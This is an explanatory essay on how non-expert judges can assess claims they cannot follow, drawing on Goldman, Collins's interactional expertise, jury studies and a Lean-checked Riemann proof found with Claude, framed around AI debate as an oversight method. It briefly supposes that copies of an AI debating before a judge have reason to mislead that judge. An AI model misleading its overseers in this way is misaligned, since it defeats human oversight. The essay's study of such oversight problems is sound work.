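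Unlike the followers, copies of one AI can give different answers to the same question. Asking several may catch a random slip, but not a mistake they all learned in training. Models from different companies are more independent, though they were trained on much of the same text. Goldman warns that human experts in one field often share influences too.

Credentials can't separate two copies either, since both would have passed the same tests. Signs of bias can't separate them because both sides in a debate have the same reason to mislead the judge. Such signs can be very informative about people, though. Goldman cites a study of published reports on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of reports sponsored by nonprofit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies.

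Goldman thinks track records may be the novice's best evidence. Today, only an expert can say whether there will be a solar eclipse in Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone there that day will be able to see whether it happens. If someone keeps getting such predictions right, a novice can infer, without learning any astronomy, that they have special knowledge.

Two copies of a model have the same track record, so it can't help a judge choose between them. But developers could still measure how often debates lead judges to the right answer on questions that the developers can check later. That would be evidence about the whole procedure, even if the judges didn't understand the subject. The main weakness is that a good record on these questions may not carry over to questions whose answers can never be checked.

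### Learning to talk like a physicist

A judge could also aim for something between ignorance and real expertise. The sociologists Harry Collins and Robert Evans use the term "interactional expertise" for fluency in the language of a field without the ability to practise it. Someone with this expertise can discuss an experiment with the people who run it, follow their disagreements and ask sensible questions.

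Collins had this kind of expertise in gravitational-wave physics, which he had studied as a sociologist since the early 1970s. In a test published in 2006, he and a gravitational-wave physicist each answered seven questions that another specialist had set. Nine researchers in the field read both sets of answers and tried to pick out the physicist. Seven couldn't decide, and the other two chose Collins.

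The questions needed no calculations, but Collins couldn't have answered them all from memory. One asked whether a detector could measure a wave that made a ring of particles grow and shrink while staying round. Answering such questions is close to what earlier sections called transfer. The test is encouraging because it suggests that people can acquire a field's concepts mainly through conversation, without years of laboratory work or advanced mathematics. But it involved only one very unusual sociologist, and it tested whether he could sound like a physicist, not whether he could settle a dispute between two physicists.

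Collins also took about three decades to pass, though he didn't spend all of that time on physics and could probably have passed earlier. Collins and Evans think reading isn't enough, because published papers don't show which results people in the field take seriously. A judge would have to spend a long time talking to those people. If a concept exists only in an AI system, the judge could talk only to that system and its copies, and would probably pick up their mistakes along with their vocabulary.

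### What jurors do with unfamiliar science

Courts regularly ask laypeople to choose between experts after a few hours or days of testimony. Valerie Hans and colleagues (2011) studied this in *Science in the Jury Box*, using evidence about mitochondrial DNA. People inherit this DNA only from their mothers, so brothers and sisters normally share it, as do many people who don't know they are related. A match between a suspect and a hair from a crime scene therefore narrows the possible sources but doesn't identify one person.

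Suppose a suspect matches a hair in evidence, and one person in a thousand would match it. A juror might conclude that the suspect is 99.9% likely to be the source of the hair, forgetting that a city of 500,000 people would have about 500 matches. Another juror might dismiss the evidence because of those 500 people, although it rules out almost everyone else. Both jurors understand every word of the testimony but cannot use it correctly.

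In the study, 480 people from a jury pool in Delaware watched a video of a mock robbery trial and deliberated in 60 juries of eight. Jurors with more education or more courses in science and mathematics understood the DNA evidence better. Prior knowledge seems to matter for jurors as it does for students.

Jurors also have trouble noticing when a study is badly designed. Bradley McAuliff and colleagues (2009) gave 248 jury-eligible people a written account of a trial in which an expert described his own research on witnesses' memory. The study was either sound or had one of three flaws: no control group, a confounding factor, or an experimenter who could have influenced the results. Readers rated the sound study higher than the one without a control group, but no higher than the other two flawed studies. The experiment didn't test how much it would have helped to have an opposing expert point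 out the flaws.

When jurors can't follow the evidence, they seem to judge the witness instead. In an experiment by Joel Cooper and colleagues (1996), mock jurors watched a trial about whether a chemical had caused a worker's illness. An expert with outstanding credentials was more persuasive than one with weaker ones when the testimony was complex, but not when it was simple. Judging the witness is roughly what Hardwig would recommend, and it may often lead jurors to the right verdict. But a judge who tried this with two copies of one AI would have little to go by except their style. The weak AI judges that took the critic's word instead of checking it also gained nothing from the criticism.

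### Seventeen million lines that nobody had read

In mathematics, a computer can do nearly all of the checking. The Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859, is that all the points where the zeta function equals zero lie on a single line, apart from some trivial ones (Maier, 2026, *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*). The zeta function encodes the prime numbers, so the hypothesis would limit how far the number of primes up to a given size can stray from its expected value.

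On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis that he had found with the company's AI, Claude. He published no paper, only 175,187 files in Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check. The files contained about 17 million lines, which would take a person about 590 days to read at one line per second for eight hours a day. Alpöge said that written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages (Torres, 2026, *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*).

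*What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) defines a formal proof as one that has been checked exhaustively down to the basic rules of logic. In Lean, a small program called the kernel does this checking. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) recommends also running checkers written by other people, in case the kernel has a bug. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) reports that one of these checkers accepted the whole proof in less than 28 minutes. The day after the release, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026) certified that the proof was correct.

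This is recursive explanation taken as far as it can go. Every step is so small that checking it requires no understanding, and the program checks them all, so the result doesn't depend on anyone's ability to find a flaw. Human readers are much less dependable with long arguments. On 20 November, the day Alpöge released his proof, the mathematician Ravi Vakil posted Alessandro Masullo's 940-page draft proof of a more general hypothesis, written without AI. According to Torres, another mathematician had already spent months reading the draft. Within about eight hours, readers using AI models had told Vakil about problems in it.

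People still had to check that the theorem was stated correctly. In a post on the blog Xena, *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), the mathematician Kevin Buzzard shows how easily this can go wrong. Fermat's Last Theorem is that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is 3 or more. A version with "natural numbers" instead of "positive whole numbers" looks fine, and Lean accepts it as a statement. But Lean counts zero as a natural number, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false.

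Nobody could prove that version, but other slips can produce a statement that is true and much weaker than it looks. The code may also prove a different result. In October 2026, OpenAI released Lean code for 290 of its new theorems, and Buzzard reports that in about 38 cases the code didn't state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI hadn't said that it did. In one case, the code proved an impressive corollary but not the 1960 conjecture that the paper was about.

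The Riemann hypothesis was relatively easy to check in this respect. Mathematicians had already written the definitions and the statement for Mathlib, Lean's main mathematical library, as *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) describes. Experts in number theory had vetted them, and two separate tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matched the statement in Mathlib. A layperson who has never heard of the zeta function can rely on those experts, as Hardwig describes.

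That is harder when the definitions are new. The company Axiom has a computer-checked proof of another famous theorem, the classification of finite simple groups. The theorem's statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions in an AI-written library, and Buzzard hadn't met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the most intricate ones. He thinks the best evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom's system proved it, presumably because a version with mistakes would probably be false and so impossible to prove.

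A written explanation doesn't necessarily help people understand a computer-checked proof. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen found in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (2026) that the Lean proof behind OpenAI's result on the equations of fluid flow doesn't correspond to the written proof. The computer-checked result stands, but someone who has followed the written proof hasn't followed the argument the computer checked. A judge who relied on a debater's plain-language summary of a formal proof could be in the same position.

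The mathematician Benjamin Friedman argues in Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026) that believing a claim because Lean has verified it is "basically an appeal to authority". This is fair, since hardly anyone has checked the software, but a proof checker is an unusually good authority. It has no stake in the outcome, it does the same simple thing every time, and anyone with a powerful enough computer can repeat the check with different software. Two of the programs that accepted the Riemann proof come with formal proofs that they can't accept a false proof.

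Nobody has to follow the proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis to know that the hypothesis is true. Mathematicians knew it was true within a day, but most couldn't have said why, and understanding the proof has taken much longer. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026), a draft guide for human readers, runs to 265 pages and still leaves 13 intermediate claims without a complete proof. The argument may become much easier to follow, because a second Lean version, which appeared five days after the first, needs only about 76,000 lines.

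### Which claims can a program check?

A program can do this only if someone can state the claim exactly and the rules settle whether it is true. Claims about software often meet both conditions, but the statement can again be flawed. Suppose a developer wants a program that sorts lists, and asks for a proof that its output is always in order. A program that always returns an empty list would pass, because the developer forgot to say that the output must contain the same items as the input. Someone could notice this omission without knowing how the program works, but they would need a clear idea of what sorting is.

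In physics, a proof checker could confirm that a theory implies a particular conclusion, such as that broken supersymmetry gives the lowest-energy state an energy above zero. But confirming that the theory describes the real world takes experiments, and someone has to judge whether those experiments were sound.

Plans are harder to check, because only parts of them can be stated exactly. For a new transit system, a program can check that no driver has to be in two places at once and that the total cost is under budget, but not that enough people will use the trains. That is a forecast, and passenger numbers will eventually show whether it was right, so forecasters can build the kind of track record that Goldman recommends. Track records work well for predictions about next month, but much less well for a one-off decision whose effects take 20 years to appear.

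Whether the line is worth demolishing a street for is a question of value, which neither a proof nor a later observation can settle. The judge may not be a novice on this question, since the people who live in the street know better than any planner what losing it would mean to them. But they still need a truthful account of what the plan would do, and if its consequences involve unfamiliar concepts, they again face the problem of judging claims they don't understand.

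With a proof checker, a judge doesn't have to follow the argument but still has to understand the statement being proved. A track record can let the judge skip both, but only for the kinds of question whose answers eventually become known. Interactional expertise doesn't require the practical work or most of the mathematics, but the judge still has to learn the concepts, which may take years. Deferring to an expert is the only substitute that works for every kind of claim, and it requires knowing whom to trust. When two copies of one AI disagree about something that can't be formalised or checked later, the judge has almost nothing to go on except the arguments, so it matters again how much of them the judge understands.
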